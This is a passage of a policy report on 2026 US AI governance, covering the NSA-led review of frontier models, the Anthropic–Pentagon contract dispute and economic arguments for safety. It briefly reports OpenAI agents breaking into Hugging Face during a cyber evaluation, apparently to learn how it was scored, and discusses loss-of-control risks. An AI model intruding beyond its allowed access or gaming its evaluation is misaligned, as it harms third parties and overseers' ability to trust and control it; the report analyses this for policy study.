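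Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks the administration overreacted because it did not feel included in Anthropic's decisions. Leicht says officials were satisfied only after agonising rounds of negotiation, in which Anthropic demonstrated the classifiers, or automatic filters, that make Fable refuse dangerous requests. The Pentagon had also been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell how much the government was responding to the model and how much to the company.

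On 26 June, without waiting for an order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "Bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a full launch.

### How the review works

Officials finished the review framework by their deadline of 1 August but declined to publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that they would not say who had seen it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. On 4 August, the White House showed the final text to invited companies but did not let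 them scan or photograph it. A month later, *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reported that the companies were essentially working from memory.

The order and a series of leaks nevertheless give a fair picture of the process.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition, and one person involved summed up the definition as "you know what I mean".

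A company gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or banks. The company and the government choose those partners together. Several officials, rather than one agency, share the review, and the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension, or what happens when they run out. By August, about 100 organisations had early access to models, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

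The order sets no penalty for a company that declines, and De Mooy explains that a president cannot create one by executive order without a law to back it. But any company thinking of refusing has seen what happened to Fable. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the arrangement relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The Congressional Research Service warns that the system will have gaps if major developers stay out.

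Semafor reported concern that companies that had not taken part in the discussions might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Smaller laboratories fear that the secrecy will entrench the big ones, according to Fortune (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that groups on the left and right had joined forces to demand publication.

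The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, and these include the strongest Chinese models. In a letter released by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Ro Khanna cited a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. The test found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The gap is understandable, since Washington has no obvious way to make a Chinese company submit a model, but it means that the review applies to the developers who are already the most cooperative.

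Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the test questions would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is sensible in principle, but argues that the government could publish what triggers a review while keeping the tests secret. For decades, export rules on encryption stated the key length at which controls applied, so companies could work out their obligations even though the government's methods of assessment were classified.

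### Does the review cover loss of control?

Judging by the published documents, the government's testing almost certainly does not cover loss of control. Testing under the order covers only cyber capabilities. The framework's undefined phrase "national security risks" could include more, and so could CAISI's list of dangers "such as" cyber, biological and chemical ones. But neither text names loss of control, and the Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift away from safety, in the sense of making AI follow human values, towards protecting AI and other systems from outside threats.

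A test of cyber skill is relevant to loss of control because an AI system would need to be good at hacking to escape its developer's computers. But the model is presumably told to attack during the test, so the result doesn't show whether it would attack without being told, which is what people worried about loss of control want to know.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an evaluation of their cyber skills. METR found that their actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. A review of OpenAI's next release would probably have confirmed that the model was good at hacking, which OpenAI was already trying to measure.

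Government review would also have come too late, because the agents ran on an internal model and officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The order doesn't require anyone to tell the government about an accident while a model is still in internal use. The final framework, which companies saw after the break-in, included no process for reporting such accidents publicly. Some states have passed reporting laws, but according to Axios they would not have covered what happened at Hugging Face.

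The government does ask for control over the AI it buys. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security, which says that the systems agencies adopt should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". CAISI looks for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but its remit mentions this only for adversaries' systems. An American model might also hide its intentions, and by leaving this out, the remit reflects the habit of looking for danger abroad, which Wæver warned about in environmental policy.

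CAISI's scientists can study a little more than their instructions suggest. Their research blog includes work on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which is close to what happened in July. But nobody has to hold back a model because of what they find.

### Is this licensing without a law?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the government now has a de facto licensing system for AI, first in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and then in Lawfare. Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step created the system. The government took one company's models off the market, a second company then asked before launching, and officials told it when it could go ahead. The president now has a say in who gets a powerful model and when, with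 no authority from Congress and no public rules. Conner worries that a president could use this to help an ally's company or give one political party early access.

Critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

The order's wording contradicts them. It says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the president could not have created one anyway, because he would have needed a new or existing law to authorise it and the order invokes none. It added that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt without such a law.

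Both descriptions can be true because the disclaimer covers only that one section of the order. It does not limit the Commerce Department's export powers, which the department used against Anthropic. The government can correctly call its review voluntary, but every company knows that a different office can use export powers to stop a release.

"Licensing" is still a generous word for this arrangement, because AI companies need to pass a test without being told what it is, and they have nowhere to appeal. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

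The evidence for a settled system is also limited. The government has openly forced only one company to withdraw models, and OpenAI's delay lasted 12 days. Conner concedes that another administration might have taken the same action against Mythos and that the action may have been legitimate, but nobody had a way to check whether it was.

The June episode is partly encouraging for AI safety, because the government showed that it could stop the release of a frontier model, which many people had thought politically impossible. But without criteria, the government can use this power for any purpose, including holding back a safe model or approving a dangerous one from a favoured company.

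### What made the government act?

The security argument alone led the government to do very little. CAISI already had a national security remit in June 2025, but for the next ten months the administration kept treating regulation as the main threat to American AI. Then a model appeared that could find serious flaws in other people's software, and in about ten weeks the government signed testing agreements, issued an executive order and imposed an export ban.

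The break-in at Hugging Face happened after all of those measures, so it cannot explain them. OpenAI had already fully launched GPT-5.6 by then, if the reported timetable is right. The break-in might have shaped the framework, which officials were still finishing, but the lack of any public incident reporting suggests it had little effect.

However, a capability leads to government action only if it alarms officials who can act, and here the security framing probably did matter. Mythos threatened banks, power grids and government networks, which several agencies already had a duty to protect, and the intelligence agencies could understand the danger at once. The Hugging Face incident was also a cyberattack, and in some ways a more alarming one, since nobody had ordered it. But the attacker belonged to an American company, no foreign enemy was involved, and no agency was responsible for stopping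 a developer from losing control of its own agents.

The government accordingly took control of who could use the model after Mythos, but made an agreement with the companies after Hugging Face. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

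The accord deserves some credit. An audit of how a company contains its agents could catch the failures behind the July attack, which a test of cyber skill would miss. For now, the companies can ignore the terms without breaking any law, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving them legal force. In that case the break-in, or the accumulation of incidents after it, would have led to binding terms, which the security review did not attempt.

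This is only one sequence of events under one president, so it isn't enough to separate the causes clearly. Biden's order suggests that governments can act before a scare. It imposed reporting duties in 2023, long before any model could do what Mythos did, and addressed a much wider set of harms. Even so, its power to compel companies came from the Defense Production Act, a security law from the Korean War.

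The most likely explanation is that the government acted urgently because it could see what AI could do, and that its existing security duties determined which dangers it responded to seriously. Officials may therefore listen to advocates who present loss of control over AI as a security threat, but not adopt a policy on it unless an agency with real power comes to see it as its own problem.

### Leicht's two forecasts

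Anton Leicht published two essays 17 months apart that reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether the security services would take over AI policy. They are useful because the first sets out what would have to happen for its conclusion to change.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025), Leicht used "securitisation" to mean any shift of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to national security ones. Several prominent authors had just predicted that this would happen fast. Leicht doubted it, because defence contracts for AI were tiny and Trump had talked almost entirely about civilian uses when he presented a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI.

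There were also solid reasons for the government to stay out. Companies were making rapid progress with private money, which investors might withdraw if the state took over. Competition among the companies kept America ahead. The technology investors in Trump's coalition wanted the government to leave the industry alone, and few people in power wanted to spend public money on it. Leicht suspected that many predictions of a takeover were attempts to bring one about, by defence contractors seeking business, big laboratories seeking protection from rivals, and safety advocates seeking an argument that Republicans would accept.

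Leicht thought those safety advocates should be careful, because once policy became secret, officials could dismiss outside experts by claiming to know things they couldn't disclose. Secrecy and defence budgets would also be hard to undo. And if governments started treating AI as a military contest, companies might cut corners on safety to win it.

In *Locked Down* (August 2026), Leicht predicts the opposite, that "securitisation will proceed accordingly". Leicht argues that AI has become too dangerous for the state to leave alone, and that officials can always ask one more question that a company cannot answer to their satisfaction. For example, if a developer says its filters will stop most misuse, an intelligence official will ask about the rest.

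Leicht's essay gives a plausible account of how a voluntary review could become binding in practice. At first the NSA only looks at each model before anyone else. After a few weeks with one, officials find something worrying and realise they could intervene. They may not need to do so formally, because they can delay a release by finishing the tests a little later or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday. The developer waits because offending them would be worse. Leicht expects each new restriction to start as an overreach and shrink after protests, with some part of it becoming permanent.

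Leicht still dislikes the prospect, and worries that outsiders who want to discuss the dangers of a new model will find that the decision-makers are all in the Situation Room. He proposes sharing power with civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators. He cites CAISI as a hopeful example, because officials had seemed ready to let it close but then found they needed its skills.

The two essays contradict each other less than they seem to. The first acknowledged that national security could outweigh all the barriers it described, "especially driven by some external shock", and Mythos was such a shock. Some of those barriers also held. The government has not nationalised a laboratory or paid for a training run, and opponents of the order got the review cut by two thirds.

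Events since August support the second forecast only in part. Leicht expected open models to face restrictions first, but the framework explicitly exempts them. The White House stopped blocking British access to new models after a few weeks, and the September accord left the companies to supervise themselves. In the forecast's favor, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in early October to coordinate federal policy. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* names its four leaders. One runs the intelligence community, another runs research at the Pentagon, and the other two head the consumer protection and federal personnel agencies. The security services therefore have a large share of the power but not all of it.

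### Six tests for the American system

The baseline here is Biden's order and the institute founded alongside it.

| Test | Late 2023 to January 2025 | December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "The full spectrum of AI risk" | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers; review of closed models only | Much narrower |
| Strictness | Duty to report, but no binding safety limits | A secret threshold for review, and no known safety limits | Impossible to judge |
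| Authority | Could demand information but had not stopped a release | Voluntary on paper; has forced a company to withdraw models | Stronger in practice, weaker in law |
| Independence | Civilian scientists who relied on companies for access | The NSA director decides which models count; CAISI has lost two leaders | Worse |
| Openness | Some test results public | Secret framework; CAISI told to pause its reports | Worse |
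| Durability | An order that the next president revoked | Another order that the next president can revoke | No change |

In June, days after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about it on 26 June, and his office argued that publishing good research makes American AI more competitive.

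CAISI has still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the instruction. Either officials relaxed the pause or they applied it less strictly to foreign models. If CAISI reported only the flaws of Chinese models, it would be doing useful intelligence work, but the public would learn little about the models most Americans use.

In his letter, Khanna cites reports that the White House abruptly ousted two CAISI leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls, and asks why. The NSA is more independent of industry than an auditor the companies choose, because it does not depend on AI companies for its income, but it is much less independent of the president. It is also likely to use the hacking skills it is supposed to assess.

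The system's clearest weakness is that a new president could drop the June measures as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's, because they rest on an executive order, an unpublished document and a strained reading of export law. Members of the House of Representatives formed an AI safety caucus in November 2026, which gives interested members a place to organise but has no power of its own. Only an act of Congress could define what the NSA looks for or give companies somewhere to appeal.

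## Do safety limits hold when the military wants the technology?

When a company limits what a military may do with its AI, the limits last only as long as the military accepts them or has no other supplier. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on the use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a risk to national security. Courts have disagreed about whether the declaration was legal. By September, the department had moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers anyway.

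### A threat and an asset

Security gives a government one reason to restrain AI and another to acquire it faster. A model that can break into a power company's computers is a threat if criminals get hold of it, but the government also wants to have it before a rival does. Both reasons grow stronger as the model gets better at hacking. Governments that regulated river pollution didn't face this conflict, because the pollution was of no use to them.

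At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he might bar it as a danger to the military's supply chain. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to treat the company as essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the meeting. It also cites news reports that the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, while the government was defending its ban on the company in court.

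### The two limits

Anthropic was already deeply involved in military work. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations. They prohibited only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets by itself.

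Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes it possible to monitor people in ways existing law does not address, so allowing any "lawful" use would permit too much.

The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms on a deployed model.

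In January, Hegseth had ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts, under a heading that included "Out with Utopian Idealism". Anthropic rejected his ultimatum on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even for non-military work.

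The department's best argument is that a vital supplier shouldn't control lawful military uses of its technology. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, raises this objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but have no say in who runs Anthropic. A commander also can't plan an operation around a tool whose maker might object halfway through.

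Anthropic had offered to help the department switch to another supplier, and the courts agree that the department was free to switch. According to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* of March 2026, the lawsuit was about the measures that went beyond switching suppliers.

### Two laws, two rulings

The Defense Department used two separate laws against Anthropic, which is why the company has both won and lost.

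The first law, from 2010, lets the department exclude a supplier if "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing.

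The government's evidence was weak. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo that an official wrote after Hegseth had announced the outcome. The official warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the government later backed away from this claim, because the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the same official emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

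The second law, from 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion under this law by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for.

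Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which the judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of an off switch did not help its case, because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and the military will need new versions.

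Training models to refuse some requests is one of the main ways developers make them safe. If such training counts as manipulation whenever the government wants what the model refuses, the government can treat an ordinary safety measure as a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

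In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kevin Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority's reading of "any person" is natural enough, but its reading of "manipulate" is harder to accept because the word ends a list that begins with "sabotage".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it probably would. Morse bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The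 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

For now, Anthropic has beaten the government-wide ban and the order to contractors to cut all ties. But the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

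Even a complete victory in court might not bring the two limits back, since no judge has suggested that the Pentagon must buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had already moved off Anthropic. The next day, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the replacements as frontier models tuned for military use.

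### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, against automated high-stakes decisions about people. But it accepted a contract that allowed any lawful use, and the clause on autonomous weapons applied only where law or department policy already required human control. A few days later, after heavy criticism, the two sides added wording to bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

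OpenAI put more trust in practical safeguards. Its models would run in the cloud rather than on weapons, its own safety filters would keep working, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater".

That criticism seems too harsh on the filters. A filter that blocks a request does more than a contract clause that nobody can check, and OpenAI's arrangement gives it more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude. The weapons clause does deserve the criticism, because its limit follows department policy, which the department can rewrite. OpenAI has published only parts of the contract, so outsiders cannot tell what happens if its filters block something a general wants. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, those filters could make OpenAI a supply chain risk too.

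After Anthropic was punished, some employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. But Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A customer can avoid one supplier's limit by buying the technology from another that doesn't insist on it.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

A risk threshold is the level of danger above which somebody has to act and below which a society accepts the danger. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed one for nuclear power. Its upper bound was about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, which Starr took to be roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. In a town of 50,000 people, that comes to 5 deaths a year. If engineers calculated that a planned reactor would cause 8, they would have to change the design, however badly the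 country needed electricity. (Starr wanted designers to aim much lower.)

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute use this history in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* to argue that the AI industry has lowered the standard for military systems. They point out that Starr, even during a nuclear arms race, thought engineers should only measure the risk and elected representatives should decide how much of it to accept. Nobody has made that decision for AI, and AI companies and safety organisations have used their own judgments instead. They justify fast adoption by warning that China will otherwise win or that a future AI could threaten humanity's existence, which makes the risks of an unreliable targeting aid seem acceptable by comparison.

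The paper also criticizes the industry for keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering but changing its meaning. In older fields, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A general-purpose model isn't built for one particular use, so a company can present a set of test scores as a safety case without anyone specifying what the system must never do.

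Events in 2026 support the arms-race part of this argument. In his January strategy, Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, and to aim to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release.

It's hard to prove in 30 days that a system rarely fails. Suppose a ministry requires that a targeting system mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one at most once in 10,000 decisions. To show this with 95% confidence, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a mistake, because a system that erred once in 10,000 decisions would have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05). Each new model needs a new set of trials, so a 30-day deadline would require 1,000 a day, all without a mistake. A simulator could easily run that many, but the results would mean little unless the simulated battles resembled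 real ones.

The evidence on existential risk supports Khlaaf and West less well. Amodei has warned about catastrophic AI for years, and his company, Anthropic, was the one that refused to let the military use its model for autonomous killing, on the ground that it was not reliable enough. But Anthropic had also helped bring general-purpose models into classified work before any public body had set a threshold for them. Talk of existential risk seems compatible with either behaviour, so it probably explains less than competition does.

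Starr's principle is also a problem for both sides of the dispute. If technologists should only measure risks, it was not Anthropic's place to decide what the military may do with AI. But a defence secretary setting the standard alone, by memo, is not democratic deliberation in Starr's sense either.

### Does winning the race make anyone safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, attacks the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". It makes sense only if the lead gained by deregulating lasts, safety rules slow companies down substantially, and getting ahead brings more security than the abandoned rules would have provided.

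Abiri rejects all three. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that weakened its rules would give up lasting protection for a brief advantage. Good rules can speed companies up by clarifying what the law requires. Weak rules make a country less secure, first by helping hackers and propagandists, then by making biological weapons easier to build, and eventually by encouraging rivals to deploy systems that nobody can control.

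The point about speed is the weakest. Abiri's evidence includes a survey of companies that tried a voluntary framework and a study of financial start-ups that got more funding after joining their regulator's scheme. Neither is much evidence about the effects of a rule that would delay a frontier model by three months, which would obviously disadvantage its developer.

The shrinking gap is better evidence, but a small difference in test scores can represent several months of work. At the end of 2026, the best open Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones.

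Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest case that those months matter in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner expected AI to start automating AI research, so that a few months would bring as much progress as several ordinary years. Researchers would need time during that period to check whether they could still control their systems. A country two months ahead of its rival would risk losing its lead if it stopped to do this, but a country one or two years ahead could spend six months on safety and stay ahead. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted much tighter security at AI companies, because the theft of a model would erase the lead.

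Aschenbrenner's argument is serious, and Abiri's figures don't refute it. Even if a two-year lead is out of reach, an eight-month lead is still better than none. Abiri also attacks a different conclusion, since Aschenbrenner wants a country to use its lead for safety, not just to have one.

It is difficult to get any company to slow down, because the national lead is spread across several competitors. If Anthropic stopped for three months, OpenAI would overtake it, even if China did not overtake the United States. Aschenbrenner argued that the government would eventually take charge of development and could then decide when to slow down, but it has not taken charge.

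What the government has done is mostly discouraging. Officials who feared losing the lead over China got the review of new models shortened, so they treated the lead as a reason to hurry. The review and the June export controls on Anthropic's models did use up a little of the lead, but the government bought that time to deal with cyberattacks. (A large lead might also frighten a rival into attacking before it is too late.)

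### The kinds of safety an army will pay for

Another hopeful argument is that armed forces have strong reasons to pay for reliability, because a weapon that fails in battle or goes off in storage can kill their own troops. They have often paid for it. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, requires programmes to identify hazards, rate how severe and how likely each one is, and get a senior official to accept any serious risk that remains.

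The military also tests AI. According to a ruling by the Northern District of California, the department and its cloud suppliers evaluated each new version of Claude before approving it. They compared its answers to realistic prompts with answers from earlier models and from people. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. A separate directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in 2023, calls for realistic testing and for senior officials to review most such weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them.

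The rules leave a lot of discretion. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate", and the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases. In May 2025, Hegseth also ordered the office that independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions to cut about half its staff. The cuts suggest that reliable AI was not a high priority for the military.

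The history of nuclear weapons shows that other kinds of safety tend to be delayed when they conflict with reliability. American weapons designers used the phrase "always/never" to mean that a bomb must always explode when the president orders it to, and never otherwise. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes how engineers who had found that a fire or a crash could set off older bombs spent many years pressing for better safety devices. Military officers tended to worry more that a bomb would fail when it was needed. They eventually accepted the devices, so the precedent is not hopeless, but the delay left dangerous bombs in service.

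The dispute over Claude shows the same preference. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability helped justify the department's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Yet Anthropic had cited unreliability as its reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The department responded to the problem by changing suppliers, although it conceded that other companies' models were just as opaque.

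| Kind of safety | The Pentagon's attitude | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Wants it, within limits | It tests each new model, but has cut its independent testers and shortened the time available |
| Protection from theft and sabotage | Wants it | It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting a top-secret clearance |
| Obedience to commanders | Wants it | It feared that Claude might refuse a task during an operation |
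| Limits on use | Resists them | It dropped a supplier over two |
| Outside scrutiny | Resists it | It held an executive's question about an operation against Anthropic |

The department's response to an Anthropic executive's question shows how little scrutiny it would accept. The executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identify the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use. The department still listed the episode among its reasons for calling Anthropic a threat, and the majority of the D.C. Circuit accepted that reason. The ruling may discourage contractors from asking such questions. Legislators also often exempt armed forces from AI rules. The European Union's AI Act, for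 example, does not cover defence.

By the report's six tests, the contract lost scope and strictness when the department rejected both limits, and only the department can now set new ones. The only gain was in openness, because the lawsuits accidentally made public emails, memos and negotiating positions that would otherwise have stayed secret.

Armies want machines that obey, and this overlaps with AI safety because a system that ignores an order to stop endangers everyone, including its owner. Research on keeping AI systems under human control should therefore appeal to generals, and they may pay for it. But a model that always obeys will also carry out an order to watch millions of citizens. To prevent that, somebody has to be able to refuse. The Pentagon has just spent most of a year getting rid of a supplier that refused.

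## Can AI safety be justified by growth and competitiveness?

A developer that loses a military customer over its safety limits can still look for customers who want safe products. Advocates of AI safety argue that people adopt AI faster when they trust it, that checking AI systems is itself an industry, and that preventing accidents saves money. Each argument justifies some safety work, but none gives a company or a government much reason to slow down. In 2025 and 2026, leaders in Europe, the United States and Britain postponed or opposed safety rules that they thought would hold back growth.

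### Does trust make people use AI?

An AI system adds little to the economy until somebody uses it. A hospital that worries about wrong diagnoses may refuse to buy even a good diagnostic tool, but it might buy one that an independent laboratory has tested. Safety rules could therefore raise growth by making cautious buyers more willing to adopt AI.

British MPs made the growth case for AI safety in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Using OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, they calculated that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. They warned that Britain would not get these benefits unless people trusted AI, and that agents escaping from test environments had already damaged trust.

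The £400 billion comes from the top of the OECD's range, and the bottom would give about £120 billion. Both figures estimate the value of AI, not of safety rules. Valuing the rules would require estimating how much less people would use AI without them.

A 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Distrust matters little to a student who can look up a chatbot's answer, but it probably matters more to a bank or a hospital, where a mistake can have serious consequences. With such buyers in mind, *Assuring growth* (2024), from the British think tank the Social Market Foundation, makes the economic case for checking AI systems. It attributes slow adoption to "concerns about data security, biased algorithms and hallucinations".

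Research on other markets suggests that certificates can change what people buy if someone has really done the checking. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades, given by public inspectors, for restaurants to display in their windows. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that diners began to pay more attention to hygiene and that restaurants' inspection scores rose. Benjamin Edelman studied the trust seals that private companies issued to websites. He found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe checked very little, so its seal was most useful to untrustworthy sites.

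Strict rules can also reduce the number of products available. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that the EU's data protection law had driven about a third of the apps out of Google's app store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps were surely of little value, but a rule that increases trust in a product does not help adoption if it also removes the product from the market.

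The weakness of the trust argument is that people adopt a system when they believe it is safe, and a company can sometimes create that belief more cheaply by advertising than by testing. In focus groups for *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), people judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks. A quality mark helps safety only if a company must do the safety work to get one.

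### An industry of inspectors

Assurance means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems so that others can rely on them. It appeals to ministers because it turns safety from a cost into a source of jobs and exports. DSIT counted 524 firms selling assurance in Britain in 2024, which employed about 12,572 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. Relative to the size of its economy, Britain's assurance market was bigger than those of the United States, Germany or France.

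Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance, and they accounted for £0.36 billion of the total. The largest group was made up of 225 AI developers. Many firms in this industry therefore also make the kind of product they check.

Two of the forecasts for this market are easy to confuse because they give similar amounts for different years and measures. The government's forecasts are for 2035, while the Social Market Foundation's is for 2030.

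| Forecast | Amount | Year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, November 2024 | £6.53 billion of value added | 2035 | The market keeps growing as it did over the previous five years |
| UK government, September 2025 | £18.8 billion of value added | 2035 | Barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed |
| Social Market Foundation, 2024 | Almost £18 billion of revenue | 2030 | Britain wins 8.5% of the world market |

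Revenue is larger than value added because it includes what a firm pays its suppliers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, cite the government's figure of nearly £20 billion but date it to 2030, five years earlier than the government does.

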